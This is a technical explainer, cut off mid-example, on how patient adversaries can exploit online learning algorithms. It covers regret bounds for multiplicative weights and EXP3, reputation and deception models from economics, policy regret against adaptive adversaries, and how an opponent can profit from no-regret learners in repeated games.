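# Adversaries that steer a learning system over time

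## What does it mean to play a long game against a learning system?

Online learning algorithms keep updating while they are in use. Examples include a spam filter that retrains on each week's mail, a program that sets prices from yesterday's sales, and a recommender that adjusts to every click. Some of the parties that supply input to these systems have reasons to mislead them, and researchers call such a party an *adversary*. The crudest adversary supplies falsehoods from the start, which a competent learner soon discounts. An adversary playing a long game behaves well, possibly at a loss, until the learner has come to rely on it, and then exploits that reliance. How well this works depends on the learning rule, what the adversary can observe, and which part of the input it controls.

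### Rounds, feedback and regret

In the standard model, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews, a learner faces the same $k$ actions in each of $n$ rounds. The actions might be prices, routes or advisers to follow. In each round the learner picks one action and receives a payoff between 0 and some maximum $h$. (Many papers count losses instead of payoffs, which reverses the signs and changes little else.)

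With *full information*, the learner then sees the payoff every action would have had. An investor who follows one tipster can check the next day how the other tips turned out. With *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. A website that shows a visitor one headline never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The name comes from slot machines, and the actions in a bandit problem are usually called "arms".

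The model assumes nothing about where the payoffs come from. Chance may produce them, or malice. No algorithm can promise a good total under those terms, so the yardstick is relative: how much better would the best single action have done over the same rounds? Write $u_a^i$ for the payoff of action $a$ in round $i$, and $a^i$ for the action the learner took. Then

$$\text{Regret}_n = \max_a \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(u_a^i - u_{a^i}^i\right).$$

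A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds $n$ grows, whatever the sequence of payoffs. Regret is calculated with each round's payoffs held fixed, even if an adversary would have reacted to different actions. *Policy regret* accounts for that reaction. *Swap regret*, a stricter measure than ordinary regret, compares what the learner earned with what it could have earned by replacing each action, every time it was played, with the best single substitute for that action.

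A no-regret learner has to randomise. Hartline shows that an adversary can predict each choice a deterministic learner will make, then assign that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing, while at least one action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds, so the average regret per round never falls below 1/2.

### Two learning rules

*Multiplicative weights*, also known as exponential weights or Hedge, is the standard rule for full information. The learner keeps a weight for each action, raises the weight by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, and picks actions with probability proportional to weight. If $U_a^{i-1}$ is the total that action $a$ has paid before round $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, the probability of choosing $a$ is

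$$\alpha_a^i = \frac{(1+\epsilon)^{U_a^{i-1}/h}}{\sum_b (1+\epsilon)^{U_b^{i-1}/h}}.$$

A larger $\epsilon$ makes the learner respond faster but also makes it less stable. With the best $\epsilon$, expected regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$.

*EXP3* adapts the same idea to bandit feedback. The difficulty is that the learner has no payoffs to enter for the arms it did not pull. EXP3 enters zero for those, and makes up for it by inflating the payoff it did see:

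$$\tilde u_a^i = \begin{cases} u_a^i/\alpha_a^i & \text{if the learner pulled arm } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the learner pulls an arm one time in four, it multiplies that arm's observed payoff by four, so its estimates are right on average. In the variant that Hartline presents, the learner also picks an arm at random in a fraction $\epsilon$ of its rounds, which keeps the multiplier from exceeding $k/\epsilon$, where $k$ is the number of arms. With ten arms and $\epsilon = 0.1$, one observation of a rarely pulled arm may still be multiplied by 100, which matters when someone else controls the observation.

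Limited feedback hurts a learner's performance even without an adversary. For EXP3, which learns only the payoff of the action it chose, the best regret bound that Hartline cites is $2.63h\sqrt{(k \ln k)/n}$ per round, where $h$ is the largest payoff, $k$ the number of actions and $n$ the number of rounds. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 13 per cent of the largest payoff, compared with 3 per cent for multiplicative weights under full information.

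### Two advisers

Suppose a learner has two advisers and must follow one in each round. Both start with weight 1, and the learner halves an adviser's weight each time that adviser makes a mistake. (For right-or-wrong advice at equal stakes, this is multiplicative weights with $\epsilon = 1$, because halving for a mistake gives the same proportions as doubling for a success.) One adviser is honest but fallible, and the other works for an adversary who always knows the right answer.

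The first ten rounds are small, with one unit at stake in each. The honest adviser is wrong in three of them, while the adversary's adviser is right in all ten.

| Honest adviser's mistakes so far | Its weight | Share of weight held by the adversary's adviser | Learner's expected loss at the next honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
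| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 | |

In round eleven the stake is 100 units. The honest adviser is right and the adversary's adviser lies. The learner follows the liar with probability 8/9, so its expected loss is about 89 units.

The adversary gave good advice for ten rounds. Over those rounds the learner lost about 1.03 units in expectation, compared with 3 if it had followed the honest adviser alone, so the adversary made it better off by nearly two units. The adversary also gave up the damage it could have done by lying in those small rounds, which was at most ten units, the total at stake. In exchange, its lie in round eleven made the learner lose 89 units. Had it lied in all ten small rounds, its share of the weight would have fallen to 1/129, and the learner would have lost less than one unit from the lie in round eleven.

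The learner failed to model two things. The first was the size of the stakes, since it halves an adviser's weight after a mistake whether one unit or a hundred was at stake. The formula above corrects for this by dividing payoffs by the largest possible payoff $h$, here 100. Ten small successes then hardly move the weights, so the adversary's adviser enters round eleven with a share of 50.5 per cent, and the expected loss falls to about 50. But the learner gets this protection by learning almost nothing from the first ten rounds, so it would have got little use out of a good adviser either. The regret bound is too loose to help here, because for two actions, eleven rounds and $h = 100$ it permits a total regret of about 550, when only 110 units were ever at stake.

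The other omission is harder to fix. The rule uses an adviser's past accuracy to predict its future accuracy, but this adviser chose when to be right. The rule is also slow to react after the disaster. One mistake halves the liar's weight to 1/2, but the honest adviser's weight is still 1/8, so the learner still follows the liar four times in five.

### Sobel's model of credibility

Intelligence services knew this problem long before computer scientists did. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow accurate and important reports over their sets, apparently so that Moscow would believe a lie at a decisive moment, though the network's leader got a warning through. *A Theory of Credibility*, by the economist Sobel (1985), gave the problem its standard form, in which one party must decide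 whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and can judge its reliability only by its conduct. A friendly sender always tells the truth. A hostile sender, whose interests run against the receiver's, can tell the truth to build its reputation or lie to exploit it. As Morris (2001) summarises the result in *Political Correctness*, the hostile sender sometimes does one and sometimes the other.

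The receiver in this model knows that hostile senders exist and may be waiting to deceive it. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, work out what this implies in a game close to Sobel's. In each of twenty periods, a sender sees whether the state of the world is 0 or 1 and sends a message. The receiver picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and then learns the true state $s$. The receiver earns $1-(a-s)^2$ and a hostile sender earns $(a-s)^2$, so one gains what the other loses. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other. A fraction $\alpha = 1/5$ of senders never lie, so a single lie exposes a hostile sender, and the receiver ignores its messages from then on.

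Let $q_k$ be the probability that a hostile sender still has a clean record when period $k$ begins, and $p_k$ the probability that it then lies. By Bayes' rule, a receiver who has heard only truth so far should put the probability of a lie in period $k$ at

$$d_k = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,q_k\,p_k}{(1-\alpha)\,q_k+\alpha}.$$

The strength of a clean record as evidence of honesty depends on $q_k$. If hostile senders lie early, few of them keep clean records, so a clean record is strong evidence of honesty. If they all wait for the big period, then $q_k = 1$ and honest and hostile senders have identical histories. The receiver learns nothing from them, and its suspicion stays at its prior level, $1-\alpha$.

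Ettinger and Jehiel show that in equilibrium hostile senders cannot all wait until the key fifth period to lie. If they did, receivers would expect it, and the lie would earn only 0.2, while an unexpected lie in the first period would lead to a total of 3 over the five periods. Hostile senders therefore spread out their first lies. A hostile sender who has not yet lied does so with probability 0.477 in period one, 0.447 in period two, 0.368 in period three, 0.177 in period four and 1 in period five. About 15 per cent of hostile senders reach period five without having lied. They make up roughly 38 per cent of all senders who do, so after four truthful messages the receiver still allows a 38 per cent chance that the fifth is a lie.

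A less careful receiver makes far less allowance for a lie. Ettinger and Jehiel describe a "coarse" receiver, who knows that hostile senders lie half the time overall and assumes that this rate holds in every period, regardless of history. Each truthful message then halves the odds that the sender is hostile. This is the halving rule from the two-adviser example, applied to two hypotheses instead of two advisers. After four truths, the coarse receiver puts the chance that the next message is a lie at one in ten. By waiting, the hostile sender loses about 0.75 over the first four periods and gains an extra 2.8 in the fifth.

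Real people seem to behave more like the coarse receiver. When Ettinger and Jehiel ran the game with students in Paris, about 27 per cent of the human senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This was nearly twice the equilibrium rate, and these senders earned more than the others. The published version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, reports a figure of roughly 25 per cent across several variants, and most receivers showed no caution at the key period. But when the game ended straight after the key period, only 5 per cent of senders used the tactic, which neither the equilibrium nor the coarse-receiver account explains well.

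A learner can benefit from an adversary's efforts to earn its trust. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) considers a board that fills a post five times. It can hire a safe candidate worth 0.5 per term, or an able one who is worth 1 when he behaves and 0 when he does not, and who is loyal with probability only 1/3. For a single term, the board should hire the safe candidate. Over five terms, a disloyal candidate behaves perfectly for the first three and with probability one half in the fourth, to stay credible. The board's expected total is then about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from hiring the safe candidate every time. The learner with two advisers was ruined because the stake jumped a hundredfold, which made the adversary's final gain far larger than the value of all the good advice that came before.

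Relationships that begin without trust often raise the stakes over time, which can protect the trusting side if the stakes grow at the right pace. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) study a repeated game in which the receiver of advice, not the sender, may have a hidden bias. When the possible conflict is large, the best equilibrium for both sides starts with low stakes and raises them at a pace that keeps a biased receiver indifferent between exploiting its position now and waiting.

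Noise makes the receiver's task harder. In Sobel's model one lie exposes the adviser, but an honest adviser with imperfect information is sometimes wrong too. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to this case and found that an insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out. In the example of the two advisers, if the learner knew that honest advisers are right only seven times in ten, a perfect run of ten should have made it suspicious, since an honest adviser would manage one less than 3 per cent of the time. The adversary would have been harder to detect if it had made a few deliberate mistakes.

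Suspicion of biased advice can also keep unbiased advisers from sharing what they know. In Morris's two-period model, a biased adviser wants the same decision every time, say option 1. In the last period this adviser has no reputation left to protect and always recommends 1, so the receiver discounts that recommendation according to the adviser's reputation $\lambda$, the probability that the adviser is unbiased. If an unbiased adviser's information is right with probability $\gamma$, advice to choose 1 should leave the receiver with a belief of $(1-\lambda+\lambda\gamma)/(2-\lambda)$ that 1 is correct. For $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 90 per cent when the adviser is certainly unbiased and 63 per cent when $\lambda$ is one half. Because a better reputation makes later advice more persuasive, a biased adviser gives less biased advice in the first period. But an unbiased adviser who cares about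 later influence also has a reason to avoid recommending 1, even when it is right. Morris proves that if this concern is strong enough, no information gets through in the first period.

### What the adversary can see and touch

The adversary with the lying adviser could have written down its whole plan before round one, because it never needed to watch the learner. In learning theory, such an adversary is called *oblivious*. An oblivious adversary cannot react to the learner's actions, but it may know the learning algorithm in every detail, so the name is slightly misleading.

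*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the types of adversary by letting the loss in round $t$ be a function $f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_t)$ of all the learner's actions up to and including that round.

- For an *oblivious* adversary, $f_t$ depends only on the current action $x_t$.
- For an *$m$-memory-bounded* adversary, it depends on the current action and the $m$ before it. A fee for switching from one action to another needs a memory of one.
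- For a fully *adaptive* adversary, it may depend on the entire history. A supplier who never forgives a buyer for one cancelled order is of this type.

Each type includes the ones above it, so an adaptive adversary can carry out any attack that an oblivious one can, and a defence that holds against every adaptive adversary also holds against oblivious ones. Neither implication works in reverse. How much an adversary gains by watching also depends on the feedback the learner receives. Under full information, the learner's weights depend only on the payoffs, not on the actions it picked. Under bandit feedback, the weights also depend on those actions, so an adversary who sees them knows more about the weights.

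The kind of access is a separate matter. Four kinds cover most of the research.

| Access | What the adversary chooses | What limits it | Who or what suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing moves in a game | Its own action in each round | The rules, and its own payoffs | The learner's payoff |
| Changing rewards | The figure that the learner records as its reward | The total size of the changes | The true reward, which the learner no longer sees |
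| Adding data | Some of the training examples | The number or share of examples | Predictions on other people's inputs |
| Giving feedback | Ratings, clicks or preferences | The number of accounts or ratings | What the system shows to others |

These are not ordered the way the three types of adversary are, and a theorem about one can be true but useless for another. Take a bandit algorithm with two arms, where arm A pays 0.8 and arm B pays 0.5. An attacker intercepts the reward whenever the learner pulls A and reports 0.3. EXP3's guarantee covers every payoff sequence within its range, including this falsified one, so the algorithm moves to B and its regret on the reported figures goes to zero, even though it actually earns about 0.3 less per round than it would from A. The same guarantee would be useful in a game, where the learner gets the payoffs it records, however hostile the opponent.

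Defences against reward tampering don't carry over to games either, even though an attacker with full control over rewards could imitate any opponent. These defences are useful only while the total tampering stays small, and an opponent in a game makes a move in every round. A bound on the harm from a hundred altered rewards also gives no figure for a hundred planted training examples, because one false reward changes the estimate for one arm, whereas one false example can shift a model's predictions on many inputs. Attackers who act through feedback are further restricted, because a rater can usually judge only what the system shows.

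## Why does low regret not protect a learner from an adversary who reacts?

A buyer orders from supplier A or supplier B every week. The suppliers collude so that both charge 1 the week after an order from A and 0 the week after an order from B. From the second week on, a buyer who always orders from A pays 1 every week, while one who always orders from B pays nothing. The buyer who always orders from A still has no regret, because B was also charging 1 in those weeks.

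### An impossible comparison

Write $T$ for the number of rounds, $X_t$ for the learner's action in round $t$, $P_t$ for the list of its actions before that round, and $f_t$ for the loss, which may depend on all of these actions. Ordinary regret, summed over all rounds, is then

$$\max_y \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T \bigl(f_t(P_t, X_t) - f_t(P_t, y)\bigr)\right].$$

The second term is the loss from a history that could never happen. As Arora and colleagues point out, the adversary in it reacts to the actions the learner actually took, even though the learner plays $y$ instead. A learner can therefore achieve low regret either by choosing good actions or by provoking the adversary into making every alternative look just as bad, as the buyer did by ordering from A.

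*Policy regret* replaces the impossible history with one that could have happened, in which the learner plays $y$ from the start and the adversary reacts to that:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(P_t, X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\ldots,y).$$

The buyer who always orders from A has a policy regret of $T-1$. Against an oblivious adversary, such as the one who employed the lying adviser, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

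Several papers prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for EXP3 against "adaptive" adversaries, but Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) warn in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that these bounds are for ordinary regret and imply nothing about policy regret. The bounds are easy to misread as a guarantee against an adversary who reacts.

### One action, punished for ever

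No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues' proof takes only a few steps.

1. The adversary studies the learner's algorithm and picks an action $y$ that the learner will choose in round one with some probability $p > 0$. With $k$ actions, at least one has $p \geq 1/k$.
2. Round one costs nothing. From round two on, every action costs 1 if the learner's first action was $y$, and every action costs 0 if it was not.
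3. The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$.
4. A learner who played any other action throughout would lose nothing, so the policy regret is at least $p(T-1)$. With two actions, that is at least half of $T-1$.
5. All actions cost the same in every round, so the ordinary regret is exactly zero.

Full information would not help, because the learner would only see identical losses for every action. The failure is not really due to a flaw in the learner either, because nothing it could observe before round one distinguishes a harmless first action from a ruinous one.

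In another example from Arora and colleagues, the algorithm is partly at fault. EXP3's probabilities follow from its past actions and losses, so an adversary who sees both can calculate them and set each arm's loss equal to its current probability. The learner's expected loss in a round is then the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least $1/k$ with $k$ arms. A learner who always played the same arm would lose far less. When EXP3 works with losses, it divides the observed loss by the chosen arm's probability, which here always gives exactly 1. Each repetition therefore cuts the arm's weight by the same factor, so the probability the adversary calculates for that arm shrinks towards zero, and so does the loss. With two arms, a million rounds and a learning rate of 0.001, a learner who never changed arms would lose about 700 in total, while EXP3's expected loss is at least 500,000.

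### Playing in blocks

Both of these adversaries use the whole history. If the adversary's memory reaches back only $m$ rounds, a learner can wait until it has forgotten. Arora and colleagues turn this into a wrapper that fits around any bandit algorithm with a regret bound against adaptive adversaries. The wrapper asks the algorithm for an action, plays it for a block of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$, and then reports the average loss as if the block had been a single round. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the wrapped version satisfies

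$$\text{policy regret} \;\leq\; \tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over $T/\tau$ blocks, multiplied by $\tau$ because each block lasts $\tau$ rounds. The second term covers the first $m$ rounds of every block, when the adversary is still reacting to the action from the previous block. After those rounds, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the learner sees what it would have seen by playing that action all along. The last term covers any rounds left over after the last full block.

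Lengthening the blocks increases the first term and decreases the second. If $R(J)$ grows like $J^q$, the best block length is of order $T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$. For EXP3, $q = 1/2$, so the best block length is about $T^{1/3}$ and policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$.

Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, blocks of 100 rounds give EXP3 10,000 blocks to learn from. Its regret over these is about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ blocks' worth, or 10,000 units, and the changes between blocks add at most another 10,000 for each round of the adversary's memory. Blocks of 10 would lower the regret from learning to about 3,000 but raise the limit on regret from changes to 100,000 per round of memory. Blocks of 1,000 would lower that limit to 1,000 but raise the regret from learning to about 32,000. The best bound is therefore of order 10,000, compared with 1,000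 for EXP3's ordinary regret.

The bound's constants matter in practice. Over a million rounds, with ten arms and an adversary who remembers one round, the leading term is about 109,000, or 11 per cent of the most the learner could lose. The bound grows in proportion to $m+1$, where $m$ is the number of rounds the adversary remembers. At $m=100$ it exceeds the most the learner could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

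A learner who knows $m$ can do better by discarding the first $m$ losses of each block. The wrapped algorithm then faces what looks like an oblivious adversary, and for linear losses Arora and colleagues get a bound that grows only with the cube root of $m$. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) uses a different method for the ordinary $k$-armed bandit, and with its chosen parameters, the regret due to the adversary's memory is of order $(m k \ln k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. The block construction also works for swap regret, and the bound has the same three terms.

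### The price of finding out

In 2012, Arora and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ is the best any learner can do or only the best a learner can do by playing in blocks. The answer came from a very mild adversary with a memory of one, who fixes all the losses in advance and adds one unit of loss each time the learner changes arms.

Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, construct losses that force regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, on every bandit algorithm when each switch between arms adds one unit of loss. All the arms share the same random fluctuations, but one arm's loss is always lower by about $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that stays on one arm sees only the fluctuations, so it cannot tell whether that arm is the better one. It can find out only by switching, and because the comparisons are noisy, detecting a gap of $\epsilon$ takes about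 $1/\epsilon^2$ switches. With a million rounds, the gap is about 0.01, and finding the better arm takes about 10,000 switches, which add about 10,000 to the loss. A learner that avoids these switches will spend much of the game on the wrong arm, losing an extra 0.01 per round, for a total that is also of order 10,000.

The hard part of the proof was keeping the losses between 0 and 1. Earlier in 2013, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had made the same argument with an ordinary random walk, which eventually drifts out of any fixed range. Losses that were independent from round to round would stay in range, but the learner could average each arm's losses and would need hardly any switches. Dekel and colleagues found a walk between these two, in which the value in round $t$ is a random step away from the value in an earlier round. The earlier round's number is $t$ with the last 1 in its binary form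 changed to a 0, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). No value is the sum of more than about $\log_2 T$ steps, so the walk rarely moves far from its starting point, and the learner learns little from any single switch.

Dekel and colleagues' explicit lower bound is $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$. For two arms and a million rounds this is only about 6 units, so the theorem shows how fast regret must grow but says little about how large it is in a particular case. They also show that an adversary can make any algorithm whose ordinary regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, including EXP3, switch arms about $T$ times, up to logarithmic factors. EXP3 without blocks therefore has close to linear policy regret against an adversary who penalizes switches.

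With full information the fee does much less harm, because the learner can compare arms without switching, and known algorithms keep regret at order $\sqrt{T}$. This advantage disappears against a slightly different adversary with the same short memory. In *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, Feng and Loh (2018) let the adversary delay each loss by one round, so the learner incurs the loss of its *previous* action, plus the fee if it has just switched. Full information shows the learner the loss it would incur for every current action, but those losses differ only by the fee. The learner still never sees what loss the other arm would have given a round earlier, and regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

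The table shows how fast the best achievable policy regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors. The values in brackets are for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) |
| Oblivious, with a fee for switching | $T^{1/2}$ (1,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) |
| Remembers a fixed number of past actions | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (10,000) |
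| Remembers everything | $T$ (1,000,000) | $T$ (1,000,000) |

### When the two regrets conflict

One might expect a learner with low policy regret to have low ordinary regret as well, since policy regret looks like the stricter standard. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that sometimes no learner can have both. Their example has two actions, and the payoff in each round depends on the last three choices:

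- if the learner's previous two actions were the same and it repeats that action, it earns 1/2;
- if they were the same and it now changes, it earns more, say 0.9;
- if they were different, it earns 0 whatever it does.

A change earns 0.9 but is always followed by a round that earns nothing, so the two rounds together earn less than the 1 that staying put would have earned. A learner with low policy regret must therefore change only rarely. But in almost every round, the action it did not take would have paid 0.9 at that moment. However the learner divides its time between the two actions, one of them would have paid at least 0.7 per round on average in the impossible history, so the learner's ordinary regret is at least about 0.2 per round.

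(The 2018 paper sets the middle payoff at 1, which leaves a loophole. A learner who plays A, A, B, B in rotation then averages 1/2 and has neither kind of regret. Any value strictly between 1/2 and 1 closes it.)

Such payoffs would suit an adversary who wants the learner to incur regret. An opponent with interests of its own may behave differently, and a more reassuring theorem in the same paper covers that case. The theorem concerns *stable* learning algorithms, whose mixed strategies would change very little, summed over the whole game, if the other player's last $m$ moves were changed. EXP3 and multiplicative weights are both stable, with a total change of order $m\sqrt{T}$. If both players use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret.

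However, this theorem covers only how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had played $y$ for the last $m$ rounds. An opponent whose algorithm adds up payoffs over the whole game would hardly react to so few rounds, but it might have learned to do something else entirely if the learner had played $y$ from the beginning. The theorem does not cover such slow effects, and an opponent can use them to earn more than the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get by announcing a fixed mixed strategy.

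Policy regret also changes what counts as a stable outcome. When all players have low ordinary regret, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player gains by switching to a fixed action if the others carry on as before. Players with low policy regret approach what the 2018 paper calls a *policy equilibrium*, which takes into account how the others would react to the switch. Policy equilibria include all coarse correlated equilibria and some other outcomes.

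### Markov games

In a Markov game, the players' moves also change a state, such as the position on a board, and later payoffs depend on that state. The game runs for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. For each episode, the learner chooses a policy, which assigns an action to each state and step, and the adversary responds with its own policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) gave the first results on policy regret in this setting, several of them negative.

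Bounding the adversary's memory is no longer enough, because even an adversary with no memory can change its behaviour arbitrarily from one episode to the next, and the number of episodes the learner needs can then grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Requiring the adversary to follow one fixed response rule doesn't solve the problem either. With two actions, five states and four steps, there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) deterministic policies, and the learner may learn nothing from the adversary's response to one policy about its response to another that differs in a single state. The learner may therefore have to try nearly all of them, and until it has, its policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

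Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a third condition, *consistency*. If two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the adversary must respond to both in the same way there. Under all three conditions, they get policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. They argue that a self-interested opponent would behave consistently because arbitrary responses don't increase its payoff. That argument is reasonable for a competitor, but it doesn't apply to an adversary who only wants to mislead the learner.

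This richer game allows $\sqrt{T}$ regret, while a simple bandit with a switching penalty forces $T^{2/3}$, because the adversary's rule here stays the same throughout and the hard bandit losses drift from round to round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found the same effect in bandits. When each arm's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner penalized for switching can get very close to $\sqrt{T}$ regret with only about $\log\log T$ switches.

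Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025), in *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*, extended the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to games too large to tabulate, provided that what the learner observes in some situations limits how wrong it can be in others. The latest result, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, June 2026), removes the assumption that the learner can see the state. It proves a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner who gets only partial signals. For this bound to hold, the adversary must have bounded memory and a fixed rule, and must respond similarly to policies that look similar from its side. A short run of signals must also be enough to tell different states apart.

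The algorithm resembles the block construction. It picks the best policy under the most favourable model compatible with the data. It plays this policy for $m-1$ episodes without recording anything, so that the adversary's responses settle, and then keeps playing it while collecting data. It stops early if the data contradict the model. Without this check, a single badly informed choice could last for a constant fraction of the game. A matching lower bound shows that the growth with $T$ is optimal, even against an adversary with no memory. In general, nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently, because planning with partial signals is intractable even when the learner knows the rules of the game.

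### An adversary who never forgets

Assuming bounded memory excludes an adversary who punishes the learner's first action forever. It also excludes much more ordinary adversaries, such as a supplier who never forgives a cancelled order, or any opponent running multiplicative weights, because its choices depend on payoffs from the entire game.

In an extension of the 2026 result, Arora relaxes the condition by considering an adversary who responds to a running average of the learner's past policies, in which the weight of each policy is multiplied by $\gamma$ every episode. Old policies never drop out of the average entirely, but they hardly affect it once the learner has kept to one policy for long enough. The learner has to wait about $\ln(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes after each change of policy. For $T$ = 1,000,000 episodes, that is about 1,450 episodes when $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 145,000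 when $\gamma = 0.9999$, which leaves room for very few changes.

Another approach is to limit how strongly the adversary reacts instead of how long it remembers. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, allow unlimited memory but assume that the expected loss of an action in round $t$ differs by at most $\varepsilon_t$ between any two histories, and that these bounds add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Ordinary regret and policy regret can then differ by no more than that sum, so a learner with low ordinary regret also has low policy regret.

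This condition neither implies bounded memory nor follows from it. An adversary who adds loss when the learner switches actions remembers only the previous action, but may violate this condition because the added loss can change an action's loss by a full unit in any round. The adversary who punishes the first action forever violates both conditions, since it never forgets and its reaction in every round is as large as the range of losses allows.

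## How can a patient opponent profit from a no-regret learner?

An opponent in a game tries to increase its own payoff, and harms the learner only when that helps. By contrast, an adversary that punishes a learner forever for one early choice may gain nothing. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out how much a self-interested opponent can gain if it knows the learner's payoffs and algorithm.

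In their model, the two sides play the same game for $T$ rounds. In each round, both choose an action simultaneously, and a fixed table gives each a payoff, which may be a loss. The opponent (the "optimizer" in most of this literature) wants the highest total payoff over all $T$ rounds, regardless of which rounds it comes from.

### What every no-regret learner concedes

The usual yardstick for the opponent's earnings is the *Stackelberg value*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Suppose the opponent had to announce a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each of its actions, and the learner then chose its own best response. If several responses are equally good for the learner, assume that it picks the one the opponent prefers. The Stackelberg value $V$ is the most the opponent can earn per round on these terms:

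$$V = \max_{x}\; \max_{b \,\in\, \mathrm{BR}(x)}\; \sum_a x_a\, u_O(a,b).$$

Here $x$ is the announced mixture, $\mathrm{BR}(x)$ is the set of the learner's best responses to it, and $u_O(a,b)$ is the opponent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the learner plays $b$. By announcing its best mixture, the opponent gets at least as much as it would in a Nash equilibrium, because it could always announce its equilibrium strategy.

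Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get as close as it likes to $V$ per round from any no-regret learner, provided the game is long enough. It only has to play the Stackelberg mixture in every round, with a small adjustment. Because the response it wants, $b$, may only tie with other responses, the opponent blends in a small share $\delta$ of a second mixture, against which $b$ beats every other action by at least $\kappa$. The learner then loses at least $\delta\kappa$ in each round where it plays something else, so a learner with total regret $R$ can do this in at most about $R/(\delta\kappa)$ rounds. Since $R$ grows more slowly than $T$, the share of such rounds shrinks toward zero, though this can take a long time. With a regret of 2,000 over a million rounds and $\delta\kappa = 0.01$, the learner could still play other actions in 200,000 of them.

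The second mixture exists as long as $b$ is not weakly dominated, meaning that the learner has no alternative that is at least as good as $b$ whatever the opponent does. Deng and colleagues assume that the learner has no weakly dominated actions.

### Learners that follow the running totals

To earn more than $V$, the opponent needs to predict how the learner will react to a changing history. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) identified a large class of algorithms whose reactions are easy to predict. Let $\sigma_i$ be the total reward the learner would have received so far by always playing action $i$. A learner is *$\gamma$-mean-based* if it plays action $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever some other action's total exceeds $\sigma_i$ by more than $\gamma T$. It is *mean-based* if this holds for a $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

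Multiplicative weights and common variants of EXP3 are mean-based. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a million rounds, if an action has fallen 10,000 units behind, or 1 per cent of $T$, multiplicative weights plays it with a probability of less than one in 20,000.

### Top, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues use a game with three columns to show how an opponent can use this knowledge. The opponent picks the row and the learner picks the column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

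| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.01 stands for any small positive number. In the original, it shrinks as the game gets longer.)

The opponent makes a profit only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But a learner who expects Bottom will play Mid. An opponent who announces a mixture therefore gets nowhere:

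| Announced probability of Top, $p$ | Learner's best response | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| From 1/2 to 0.99 | Right | $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0 |
| Above 0.99 | Left | 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. In an example with 1,000 rounds, the opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500. The learner is the simplest mean-based learner, which always plays the action with the highest total so far. Its totals develop as follows.

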